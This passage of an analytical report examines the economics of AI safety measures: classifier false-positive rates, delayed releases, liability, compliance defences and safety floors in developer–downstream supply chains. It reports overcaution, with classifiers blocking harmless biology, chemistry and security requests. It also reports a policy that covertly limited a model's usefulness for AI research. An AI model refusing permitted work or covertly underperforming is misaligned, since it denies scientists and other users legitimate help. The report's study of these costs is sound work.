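A refusal rate of 0.05% is low overall, but the refusals are concentrated among people whose work resembles the dangerous uses being blocked. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in mistaken refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their low-compute probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The change that nearly eliminated the extra computation may therefore have shifted some of the remaining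 burden onto scientists.

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of how safeguards affect performance. Its safeguards interrupted less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic reported that in the other sessions it performed as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic set the classifiers to send most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

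Both statements can be true. Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions, and the safeguards interrupt 90% of theirs but only 2% of everyone else's. The safeguards then interrupt about 4.6% of all sessions, yet biologists get the better model in only 10% of theirs.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, asked Fable 5 to answer 120 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, before Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards. The model blocked all 15 questions in school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, and the overall block rate of 36% reflects the tester's choice of subjects, but the difference between school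 biology and the three subjects with no blocks is hard to attribute to chance. The test used Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error instead of an answer from a weaker model.

Fable 5's classifiers, rather than the model itself, caused most of the unnecessary blocking. Anthropic's test report found that the model very rarely refused harmless requests about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

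In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards by rewriting the rules behind the classifier and retraining it. This cut blocked biology requests by 85%, and most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, so a virologist may have seen almost no improvement.

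Security researchers have a similar problem that exam questions don't reveal. Fable 5 blocked none of the 15 computer security questions in the unsigned test, but those questions cover concepts. On Anthropic's own tests of practical hacking tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress when run in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The classifiers are meant to stop criminals, but professionals who test a client's defences need many of the same skills.

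Models that give similar protection can also differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some from toxins and others harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference between the two toxin rates was not statistically significant, so Opus 4.8 gave roughly the same protection with about a sixth of the mistaken refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind, so it blocked no harmless sequences but no toxins either. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger, so these rates are only a rough measure of safety.

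Refusal rates don't measure performance losses that users can't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a policy that covertly limited its usefulness for AI research. A survey of visible refusals would not have detected this loss for the affected researchers. Anthropic withdrew the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release.

### Delay, and releases that safeguards made possible

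For most users, the most burdensome safety measure may be a delayed release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its most capable class of models, only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, and says it spent the months in between making the safeguards strong enough. In the month before launch it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

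Two months is an upper estimate of the delay that safety caused, because some of the wait may have had commercial causes. Fable 5 was newer than the preview and cost less than half as much to use, and Anthropic still limited subscribers' access because it lacked computing capacity.

From the company's point of view, the safeguards made the public release possible. Anthropic likewise says that safeguards allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

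Whether this counts as a gain in performance depends on the alternative. The safeguards deprived biologists of most of Fable 5's value compared with an unguarded release. If the alternative was no public release, releasing the model with safeguards gave most users a better model and left biologists roughly where they were, with Opus 4.8. Anthropic prefers the second comparison, but it also set the condition that the safeguards had to meet and judged that they had met it. Outside testing gives this judgement some support. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A less cautious company might have released the model unguarded, and compared with that release, the same safeguards would only have made the model less useful to its users.

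### Whether rules make safety cheaper

Some of these performance losses have shrunk very quickly, and regulators might hope that regulation was the reason. In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovate, sometimes enough to more than repay the cost of complying. In the weak form of this Porter hypothesis, rules lead firms to invent cheaper or better ways to comply. In the strong form, the firms end up more profitable than they would have been without the rules.

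For the strong form to hold, there must be a reason a firm needs a rule to make it do something profitable. In the single-developer model of the previous section, a binding floor always reduces profit, even when it raises performance, because the developer already knows all its options and has picked the most profitable one. The strong form can hold if managers had overlooked a profitable option, or if firms faced a coordination problem like the one Laufer and colleagues describe between the developer and the downstream firm.

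American car emissions are a well-studied example of the weak form. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year. The manufacturers protested that they could not meet the deadline, and the government postponed the full limits. But the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

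Carmakers had met earlier, weaker limits largely by adjusting the engine, which wasted fuel and made cars run less smoothly. A catalytic converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could tune engines for efficiency again. Converters still made cars more expensive and required unleaded petrol, so the case supports the weak form much better than the strong one.

The technical parallel with AI is fairly close. Safety training that damages a model's reasoning is like the badly tuned engine, while a classifier is more like the converter, because it acts on the model's output without changing the model.

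The economic parallel is weaker. Few drivers would have paid for a converter voluntarily, since most of the benefit went to other people, so carmakers had little reason to develop one without a rule. AI users, however, notice mistaken refusals, and AI companies pay for the computing that classifiers use. A company that has decided to use a safeguard therefore has good commercial reasons to reduce both, whether or not a law requires the safeguard.

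The evidence so far points mainly to these commercial reasons and to companies' own policies. Sharma and colleagues developed their classifiers under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments the company wrote for itself. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the earlier system's computing requirements and refusals had limited its use in real products. Anthropic said it changed the biology safeguards in August to give more users access. Companies may also have worked on safeguards because they expected regulation, but this would be hard to detect from their publications.

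Better classifiers reduce the performance that a given model loses to safety measures, but models with more dangerous capabilities need more safeguards, so the loss does not always shrink as methods improve. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, and Anthropic widened the safety margin in response. The new model still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5.

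In the one case here where a government order led directly to a new safeguard, the safeguard interfered with more harmless work. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. It then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also found that several weaker models could produce the same results as the reported technique, so the gain in safety may have been small.

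This is a poor test of the Porter hypothesis, because the order took effect immediately and set no general level of safety for developers to work towards. Carmakers had more than three years to meet a numerical target, whereas Anthropic had less than three weeks. Its situation was much closer to the fixed-budget case in the previous section, where a floor reduces performance sharply.

A better test would compare how quickly the performance loss from safeguards shrinks at different developers. If rules lead companies to build safeguards that reduce performance less, the loss should shrink faster at companies that face strict rules than at similar companies that don't. Most of the detailed figures on classifiers come from Anthropic, so researchers can't make this comparison until other developers publish theirs.

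## When a single developer exceeds the standard and when it only meets it

Even with cheaper safeguards, a developer still has to decide how safe to make its system. A developer without competitors exceeds the minimum standard when the safety level that is best for it, with the rule in place, is above that minimum. Otherwise it only meets the standard or leaves the market.

The proof assumes that profit has a single peak as safety rises. Profit increases up to the peak because each further bit of safety earns more than it costs, and decreases after it because the reverse is true. If the floor lies below the peak, the developer still chooses the peak, so the floor changes nothing. If the floor lies above the peak, any safety beyond the floor reduces profit, so the developer chooses the floor.

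In the earlier single-developer model with c = 0, let s be the private return on safety, which is the money the developer itself gains from one more unit. Safety then adds sβ − β² to profit, which is highest at β = s/2. With s = 1, the developer chooses 0.5 and exceeds a floor of 0.4. With s = 0.4, it would choose 0.2 if there were no floor, so it only meets the floor and loses 0.04 of profit. If courts then make the developer pay for harm, and each unit of safety saves it 0.5 in expected damages, its return rises to 0.9. It chooses 0.45 and exceeds the floor again.

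The preferred level also depends on the cost interaction, c, and in general is (s − c)/(2(1 − c²)). With s = 0.4 and c = −0.5 this is 0.6, so a developer whose customers pay little for safety still exceeds the floor, because safety work makes performance cheaper. With s = 1 and c = 0.5 it is 0.33, so the developer stops at the floor even though its customers pay well for safety.

Developers may also exceed the standard for practical reasons. If the only available classifier raises safety from 0.2 to 0.6, a developer facing a standard of 0.4 ends up at 0.6. A developer that is unsure how a test will come out may also aim slightly above the standard. Otherwise, whether a developer exceeds the standard or only meets it depends on what makes up s and on whether the rule changes s.

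### Customers, courts and reputation

Customers who pay more for a safer product raise s directly. Carmakers have long disagreed about how much customers will pay for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Three years later, Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its competitors use the design, and went on to build one of the best-known brands in the industry. Arbel takes Volvo as evidence that safety sells. A minority of buyers who care a lot about safety could explain both outcomes, since a brand that attracts them has a higher s than a mass-market maker. A developer lacks this reason to exceed the standard when most of its customers would rather have a cheaper or more capable model, just as Ford's customers seem to have preferred other things to seat belts.

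Liability raises s by making the developer pay for harm that its customers would ignore. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that liability was the "best way to guarantee safety" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A House Democrat has since drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

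However, a court has to trace the harm to the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it would be hard to show which agent caused them. Insurance can also weaken the incentive. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI accidents seen so far. A developer still gains from being careful if its premium depends on how careful it is. But if the insurer can't observe the developer's care and charges the same premium regardless, an insured loss adds nothing to s.

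An accident drives away a developer's future customers, so reputation can penalize carelessness as liability does, without a court. This penalty fails when the public blames the whole industry, because customers may leave careful developers too, and the careless one then bears only part of the loss it causes. Trout calls such a disaster an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979. Nuclear companies responded to that accident by setting up a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Arbel credits with spreading safety norms before regulators wrote them down. Their joint response fits this account, since no single company could have protected the industry's reputation alone.

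### One product for several jurisdictions

A developer that sells in several jurisdictions may build to the strictest standard and sell the same product everywhere. It then exceeds the minimum standard in every jurisdiction except the strictest. This pays when a separate, less safe version would cost more to build and maintain than it would bring in.

A developer that trains a model to meet one country's safety standard saves little by selling a less safe version elsewhere, because it pays for most safety training only once. A ladder maker, by contrast, saves aluminium on every weaker ladder it sells abroad. Safeguards that are easy to switch off are an exception. A developer can run a classifier in one country and turn it off in another, and it has a reason to if the classifier blocks useful work. But the developer must be able to tell its users apart, which Anthropic couldn't do reliably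 when the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5.

Arbel gives the example of Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers that redesigned products to meet American certification standards for energy efficiency. This shows that a large market can change what foreign firms build, but it doesn't show that they also sold the improved products at home.

For AI, the overlap so far is mostly in procedures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have each enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models. A developer would find it easier to write one safety framework for a model that satisfies all three states than to write three different ones. How much safer this makes the model depends on what the framework commits the developer to do.

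### Heading off stricter rules

A firm may also exceed the current standard to avoid a stricter one later, which economists call regulatory pre-emption. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat a political campaign for regulation like a rival's entry into a market. Consumers campaign only if the new rule would improve things enough to justify the cost of campaigning. Firms can deter them by making some improvements voluntarily, so that the rule would add too little to justify that cost.

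Suppose the floor is 0.4 and the developer's return is again 0.4, so it would normally stop at the floor. The public values each unit of safety at 1 and could raise the floor to 0.6 through a campaign that costs 0.15. If the developer stays at 0.4, the campaign gains the public 0.2, which exceeds its cost, so the public runs it. If the developer moves to 0.45, the campaign would gain only 0.15, which just covers its cost, so the public has no reason to run it. Moving to 0.45 costs the developer about 0.02 in profit, while a floor of 0.6 would cost it 0.12. The developer therefore exceeds the floor by 0.05. The public gets less safety than a floor of 0.6 would have provided but saves the cost of the campaign.

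Now suppose the campaign has only a 50% chance of success. Its expected gain at a safety level of 0.4 is 0.1, which is less than its cost, so the public doesn't campaign and the developer only meets the minimum standard. The developer exceeds the standard to pre-empt a campaign only if the public would otherwise find it worthwhile to run one.

Maxwell and colleagues find some evidence for the mechanism in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases where the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. Membership is an imperfect measure, because members could also put pressure on firms as customers and neighbours.

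A voluntary agreement can instead be a sign that firms have little to fear from the legislature. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may use such agreements as weak tools when political opposition has made stronger ones infeasible.

The threat of AI regulation in the United States looked fairly weak in September 2026. According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation. Trump and Congress are not rushing* (2026), company heads were asking for rules that Washington was in no hurry to write. A chief executive who asks for a rule isn't trying to pre-empt it, but may well have views on how strict it should be. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed blocking models only if they threatened more than $1 billion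 in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a firm's only aim was to keep its costs down, persuading legislators to set a low minimum standard could be cheaper than exceeding the standard.

### Harm to outsiders and safety that buyers cannot see

A hospital will pay for a medical model that recommends fewer wrong doses, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a toxin. Trout distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a firm's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt other people, and finds that market forces add much less to the safety incentive from liability when the accident is a non-product one.

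Suppose a unit of safety is worth 0.4 to customers and 0.6 to everyone else. The developer chooses a safety level of 0.2 because only customers pay it for safety, while the level that maximizes total benefit minus cost is 0.5. A minimum standard of 0.5 would close the gap. So would making the developer liable for all the harm to outsiders, since that would add 0.6 to its return on each unit of safety.

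Customers who care about safety will still pay the same for a model with a safety level of 0.5 as for one at 0.4 if they can't tell which is safer, so the developer has no commercial reason to build the safer one. A certificate doesn't solve this, because it shows that a model meets the standard but not by how much it exceeds it.

Other public information is of limited help. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but these documents describe how a company plans to manage risks. Two companies with similar plans may sell models that differ a lot in safety. Test scores are more specific, but Arbel points to studies in which safety benchmark scores closely tracked general capability, so a buyer who pays extra for a high score may only be paying for a more capable model.

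### When compliance is a defence

A developer's liability may depend on whether it met the standard. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, American common law treats breaking a safety standard as negligence in itself, but treats meeting one only as evidence of care. A developer that meets the standard can still lose in court, so it still gains from being safer than the standard requires. The Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards* attributes the courts' position to a worry that producers would stop improving safety once they knew that following standard methods protected them.

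A compliance defence changes this by reducing or removing the liability of a firm that meets the standard. The table shows the effect on the developer whose customers pay 0.4 for a unit of safety and which would owe another 0.5 in liability.

| Rule | Return on safety above the floor | Safety chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, no floor | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Liability and a floor of 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
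| Floor of 0.4, compliance halves liability | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Floor of 0.4, compliance removes liability | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Floor of 0.5, compliance removes liability | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The floor of 0.4 is slack under liability alone, because the developer's best level is 0.45. A full defence lowers that level to 0.2, so the developer only meets the floor, and the product is less safe than under liability alone. The basic result still holds, because the floor is now above the developer's best level. In this example, the developer drops to the floor once the defence removes a fifth of the liability.

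With a floor of 0.5, the defence does no such damage, because the standard already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. It therefore matters whether legislators meant a standard as a minimum or as a complete statement of how safe a product should be. Geistfeld (2023) discusses the defence separately for these two kinds of rule.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer also make a serious argument for the defence, which is that an innovation is often worth more to society than to the firm that makes it, so fear of lawsuits can keep useful products off the market. Suppose expected damages start at 0.6 and fall by 0.5 for each unit of safety. The developer in the table would lose about 0.15 even at its best safety level of 0.45, so it would never release the model. With a full defence for meeting a floor of 0.4, it would make a profit of 0.25. The public gains only if the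 product's benefits to other people exceed the harm they now have to bear themselves. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would let compliance remove liability entirely in some situations and only reduce it in others.

A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, shows how little such a defence could require. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), it would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports. BillTrack50 notes that agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements would also count as compliance, so a developer already bound by those could get the protection with almost no extra effort.

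If publishing documents is enough, the developer in the example has no floor on β. Its choice could fall from 0.45 to 0.2, although the exception for recklessness would preserve some of the incentive. OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and would make developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on liability.

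### A catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer

Liability penalizes a firm only up to what it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and faces the same penalty as if the harm had been $30,000.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safety programme costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance and prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth having. But the developer can pay for only 5% of the harm, so the programme would reduce its own expected loss by only $250 million a year, and it declines. The same limit shrinks the 0.5 that liability added to its return in the earlier example to 0.025. Its preferred safety level falls from 0.45 to about 0.21, so it only meets the floor of 0.4.

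Insurance could in principle restore the incentive if the insurer charged for the whole risk and lowered the premium for safer developers. But the developer has little reason to buy it, because 95% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Trout finds that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also cites research suggesting that managers, like other people, tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, which would lower the return further.

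Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less than due care. If courts regard the $2 billion programme as due care, a developer that runs it escapes liability altogether, so a developer worth more than $200 billion will run it. Under strict liability, where a firm pays however careful it was, the programme only halves the chance of having to pay, and the developer would have to be worth more than $400 billion to run it.

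Negligence also produces an exception to the basic result, because the developer's profit now has two peaks, one with no programme and one at due care. Without a floor, a developer worth $150 billion runs no programme, since its expected liability of $1.5 billion is less than the programme's $2 billion cost. Suppose a floor requires half the programme, which costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.75%. Stopping at the floor would cost the developer about $2.1 billion, including $1.1 billion in expected liability. The full programme costs $2 billion and removes the liability, so the developer runs all of it and exceeds a binding floor. If compliance were a full defence, the developer would stop at the floor. The $50 billion developer would stop there even without that defence.

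*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution* discusses why some firms may spend too much on safety when an accident would bankrupt them. If the accident happened, such a firm would lose any money it had saved by skipping precautions, so its victims in effect pay part of the cost of precautions. This discount is tiny for rare catastrophes. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the discount is only 1%, and a developer would overspend only if its assets came to more than about 99% of the harm.

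The number of AI developers with this problem depends on the size of the catastrophe. Trout asked in 2025 whether a liability of $20 billion would bankrupt them. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were less certain, though Anthropic is now worth many times the $60 billion or so at which Trout valued it. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover, and a catastrophe could be far larger. In the trillion-dollar example, even a developer worth $300 billion would turn down the programme under strict liability.

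Liability gives developers no incentive to prevent an event that leaves nobody alive to sue. Trout expects that work to prevent smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If so, a developer that fears lawsuits over accidents it could survive may do some of the work needed to reduce extinction risk. Safety work that helps only against the largest disasters has to be prompted by the minimum standard or by the developer's own wish to avoid those disasters.

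## How a floor works when one firm builds the model and another adapts it

When a downstream firm adapts a developer's model, the product's safety depends on the work of both firms, whereas the developer in the previous section did all the safety work. A floor on one firm's safety work can change how much the other firm does.

In a game-theoretic model of this situation, Laufer and colleagues find that a low floor on the downstream firm can make the final product less safe than it would be with no floor. Tsoy, however, finds no such effect in a game-theoretic model of a similar supply chain.

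### How the game works

In the version that the journal PNAS published in July 2026, Laufer and colleagues' game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces two floors. One applies to the developer's general-purpose model and the other to the finished product.
2. The developer chooses how much safety and performance to build into its model, or withdraws.
3. The downstream firm sees the model and adds safety and performance of its own, or withdraws.
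4. The product earns revenue, which the firms split in fixed shares. If either firm has withdrawn, both earn nothing.

The simplest case, which Laufer and colleagues work through in their first preprint, leaves performance out. Let x be the safety that the developer builds in and y the safety that the downstream firm adds, so that the product's safety is x + y. With every cost and revenue coefficient set to 1 and equal shares, the profits are:

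- Developer: ½(x + y) − x²
- Downstream firm: ½(x + y) − y²

The downstream firm chooses how much safety to add, y, after the developer has chosen its own amount, x. Each unit of safety earns the downstream firm ½, and the marginal cost of adding it is 2y, so the firm stops at y = 0.25. This doesn't depend on x, so it adds as much safety to a safe model as to an unsafe one. The developer faces the same trade-off and also chooses 0.25. The product ends up with a safety of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

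### Why a low floor can backfire

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and sets no floor for the developer. Although the product already reaches 0.5, this rule lets the developer stop doing safety work altogether. The downstream firm would like to add only its usual 0.25, but it can't sell a product at that level. It can just about cover its costs at 0.49, so it does all the work itself and earns 0.005.

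The developer's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but the developer no longer spends 0.0625 on safety, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The product becomes slightly less safe because the developer cuts its safety work by 0.25 and the downstream firm adds only 0.24. Without the rule, the same cut would have left the product's safety at 0.25 and the developer's profit at 0.125.

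Laufer offers an analogy in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient they serve and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers could relax their quality controls.

The table shows how other floors work out in the same example.

| Floors | Developer's safety work | Downstream firm's safety work | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
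|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5, product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A developer that does no safety work earns half the floor. This is more than its unregulated profit of 0.1875 once the floor exceeds 0.375, so floors from 0.375 to 0.5 backfire and make the product less safe. The worst choice is a floor just above 0.375, which reduces the product's safety by a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer, until both firms give up at a floor of 2.

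However, Laufer and colleagues note that a high floor on the product alone lets the developer squeeze the downstream firm. With a floor of 1, the developer does just enough safety work to keep the downstream firm from withdrawing, and takes all the profit.

A floor on the developer alone never makes the product less safe. If the floor is no higher than the safety level the developer would choose anyway, the developer has no reason to change that level, because the rule doesn't oblige the downstream firm to make up for a cut. If the floor is higher, the developer has to make its model safer, and the downstream firm still adds 0.25, so the product's safety rises by as much as the model's. The developer bears the cost, and a floor of 0.5 lowers its profit to 0.125 while raising the downstream firm's to 0.313.

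### How easily the firms or the regulator can prevent it

The range of floors that backfire depends on how the firms share revenue. If the developer gets 20% of revenue, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5, because a developer with a small share contributes little and so saves little by cutting its contribution. If it gets 80%, the range starts at about 0.30.

The firms might also renegotiate their shares once they know the floor. Laufer and colleagues tested this by simulating 49,686 games with three different bargaining rules, and some floors backfired under each rule. In the safety-only example, suppose the firms choose the split that maximises the product of their profits (the Nash bargaining solution). With a floor of 0.49, they give the developer about a quarter of the revenue. The developer still does no safety work, the product still ends up at 0.49, and each firm earns 0.125, a third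 less than without the floor. But renegotiation narrows the range of floors that backfire to roughly 0.466 to 0.5, so the product loses at most 7% of its safety instead of 25%. In the simulations, too, floors backfired only within a narrow range, and the effects were modest.

A simpler remedy is for the regulator to set a floor for the developer too. If the developer must reach g, it gains from doing the minimum only when the product's floor is above 0.375 + 2g². With g = 0.2, only product floors between 0.455 and 0.5 backfire. With g = 0.25, none do. A developer floor of 0.25 would have no effect without a product floor, since the developer would reach that level anyway, but here it stops the developer from leaving the work to the firm that adapts the model.

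### A floor as a commitment device

The last row of the table shows that two well-chosen floors can double the product's safety and raise both firms' profits by a third. Each unit of safety brings in 1 in total, but each firm gets only half of that, so it stops adding safety when the next unit would cost it more than ½. Both would earn more if each added 0.5 units, the point where the next unit costs 1.

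An agreement to do this would not hold, because the downstream firm moves last. Once the developer has added its 0.5, the downstream firm earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise but 0.313 if it adds only its usual 0.25, which leaves the developer with 0.125. The floors remove this temptation, which makes them what economists call a commitment device. Together, the firms would pay up to 0.125 to have them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

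Firms might also get this result through a contract, without a law. The game allows only contracts that split revenue in fixed proportions. A contract that paid the downstream firm only if the product's safety reached 1 would also hold it to its promise, provided that both firms and a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that one can read their result as showing that simple revenue sharing is a poor contract. The case for the floor as a commitment device is therefore strongest where firms can't write such contracts, for instance because a small software company can't audit a large developer's model.

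### One model, several industries

A developer usually sells the same model to downstream firms in several industries. Laufer and colleagues give healthcare, law and finance as examples, but do not determine how rules for a single industry compare with rules for all industries. Their assumptions imply that a rule for one industry can reduce safety in the others.

Suppose three downstream firms, each like the one above, use the same model. The developer pays for its safety work once but earns revenue from it in all three products, so without a floor it contributes 0.75, and each product reaches a safety level of 1. If the regulator sets a floor of 1.2 for the medical product alone, the medical firm must reach 1.2 whatever the developer does. The developer's safety work then earns it extra revenue from only the other two products, so it cuts that work to 0.5. The medical product rises to 1.2,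 but the legal and financial products fall to 0.75.

This floor is binding and has its intended effect in medicine. A regulator that looked only at medical products would consider it a success. Setting a floor for the developer at 0.75, its level without regulation, would prevent the loss elsewhere.

### What happens to performance

The full game includes performance, and each firm's costs have the same form as the single developer's earlier in this report, including the cost interaction c. With all other coefficients at 1 and equal shares, the two firms together reach the same safety and performance as that single developer. Performance is again (½ − c) times the product's safety, regardless of which firm does the safety work.

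The next table sets the product's floor 10% below its unregulated safety and gives the developer no floor.

| Cost interaction c | Safety and performance without a floor | Safety with the floor | Performance with the floor | Developer's profit without and with | Downstream firm's profit without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (interfering) | 0.333 each | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.250, 0.263 | 0.250, 0.195 |
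| 0 (separable) | 0.5 each | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.375, 0.413 | 0.375, 0.210 |
| −0.5 (complementary) | 1 each | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.750, 0.863 | 0.750, 0.255 |

The floor backfires in all three cases, making the product less safe. Performance improves slightly when safety work makes it more expensive, and gets worse when the two are complementary. In each case the developer works only on performance and leaves safety to the downstream firm, as Laufer and colleagues also found in their simulations of downstream-only floors.

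Well-chosen floors on both firms raise safety, so they improve performance when c is negative, leave it unchanged when c is zero, and reduce it when c is positive. The preprint's abstract refers to "safety and performance gains", but the performance gains depend on safety work lowering the cost of performance.

### The two general theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove that these effects don't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a firm that adds performance α and safety β pays aα² + 2cαβ + bβ², where a, b and c may differ between the firms, and that the product earns rα for each unit of performance and rβ for each unit of safety. Some floor on the downstream firm alone backfires if both firms satisfy

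c < min(√(ab), a·rβ/rα, b·rα/rβ)

This is also the condition for both firms to work on both safety and performance without a rule. When all the other coefficients are 1, it reduces to c < 1. When customers pay only 0.3 for a unit of safety, the limit on c is 0.3, the same as for a single developer. Above the limit, neither firm would work on safety without a rule, so a floor has no existing safety work to reduce.

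To see where the term a·rβ/rα comes from, suppose the developer does one unit less safety work and the floor forces the downstream firm to make up the difference. The developer's saving is worth its share of rβ, because it had set its marginal cost equal to that amount. But the extra safety work also changes how much performance the downstream firm adds by −c/a, where a and c are that firm's coefficients, and each unit of performance earns rα. The cut is profitable as long as rβ is greater than rα·c/a, which is the same condition as c < a·rβ/rα.

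The PNAS text places the floor that backfires just below the developer's own safety level. This seems to be an error. In the worked example, that floor would be just under 0.25, which can't affect a downstream firm that adds 0.25 even to a model with no safety work. The proof in the first preprint places the floor just below the safety level the finished product would have without regulation, which matches the worked example.

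The other theorem shows that safety and both firms' profits increase if the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above its unregulated level and the product's floor twice as far above its own. Laufer and colleagues prove this under a stricter condition, that the absolute value of c is below the same limit. They suggest that strongly complementary firms may have too little to gain, because the market already rewards them for doing both kinds of work.

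That lower limit may come from the proof rather than the economics. For example, when customers pay 0.3 for a unit of safety and c is −0.5, which is outside the theorem's range, raising each firm's contribution by 0.01 still increases each firm's profit from 0.3475 to 0.3514.

Both theorems show only that suitable floors exist. Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as results about a model, not as policy advice, and they don't calibrate the model to any real law. They also don't determine the shape of the regions in which floors backfire or help.

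### When the firms exceed their floors

A single developer exceeds any floor below its preferred safety level. When only the downstream firm faces a floor, the floor must be lower still for the product to exceed it. With equal shares and the coefficients above, it must be below three quarters of the product's unregulated safety level. If the floor is between that threshold and the unregulated level, the developer leaves the safety work to the downstream firm, which does just enough to meet the floor.

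Over-compliance occurs more easily when the developer also has a floor. In simulations by Laufer and colleagues, when safety work made performance cheaper (a negative c), the developer exceeded a floor that applied to it alone, and both firms exceeded their floors when both had one. This happens because a negative c raises the safety level each firm would choose without a floor. A developer with its own floor of 0.4 exceeds it once c falls below −0.375.

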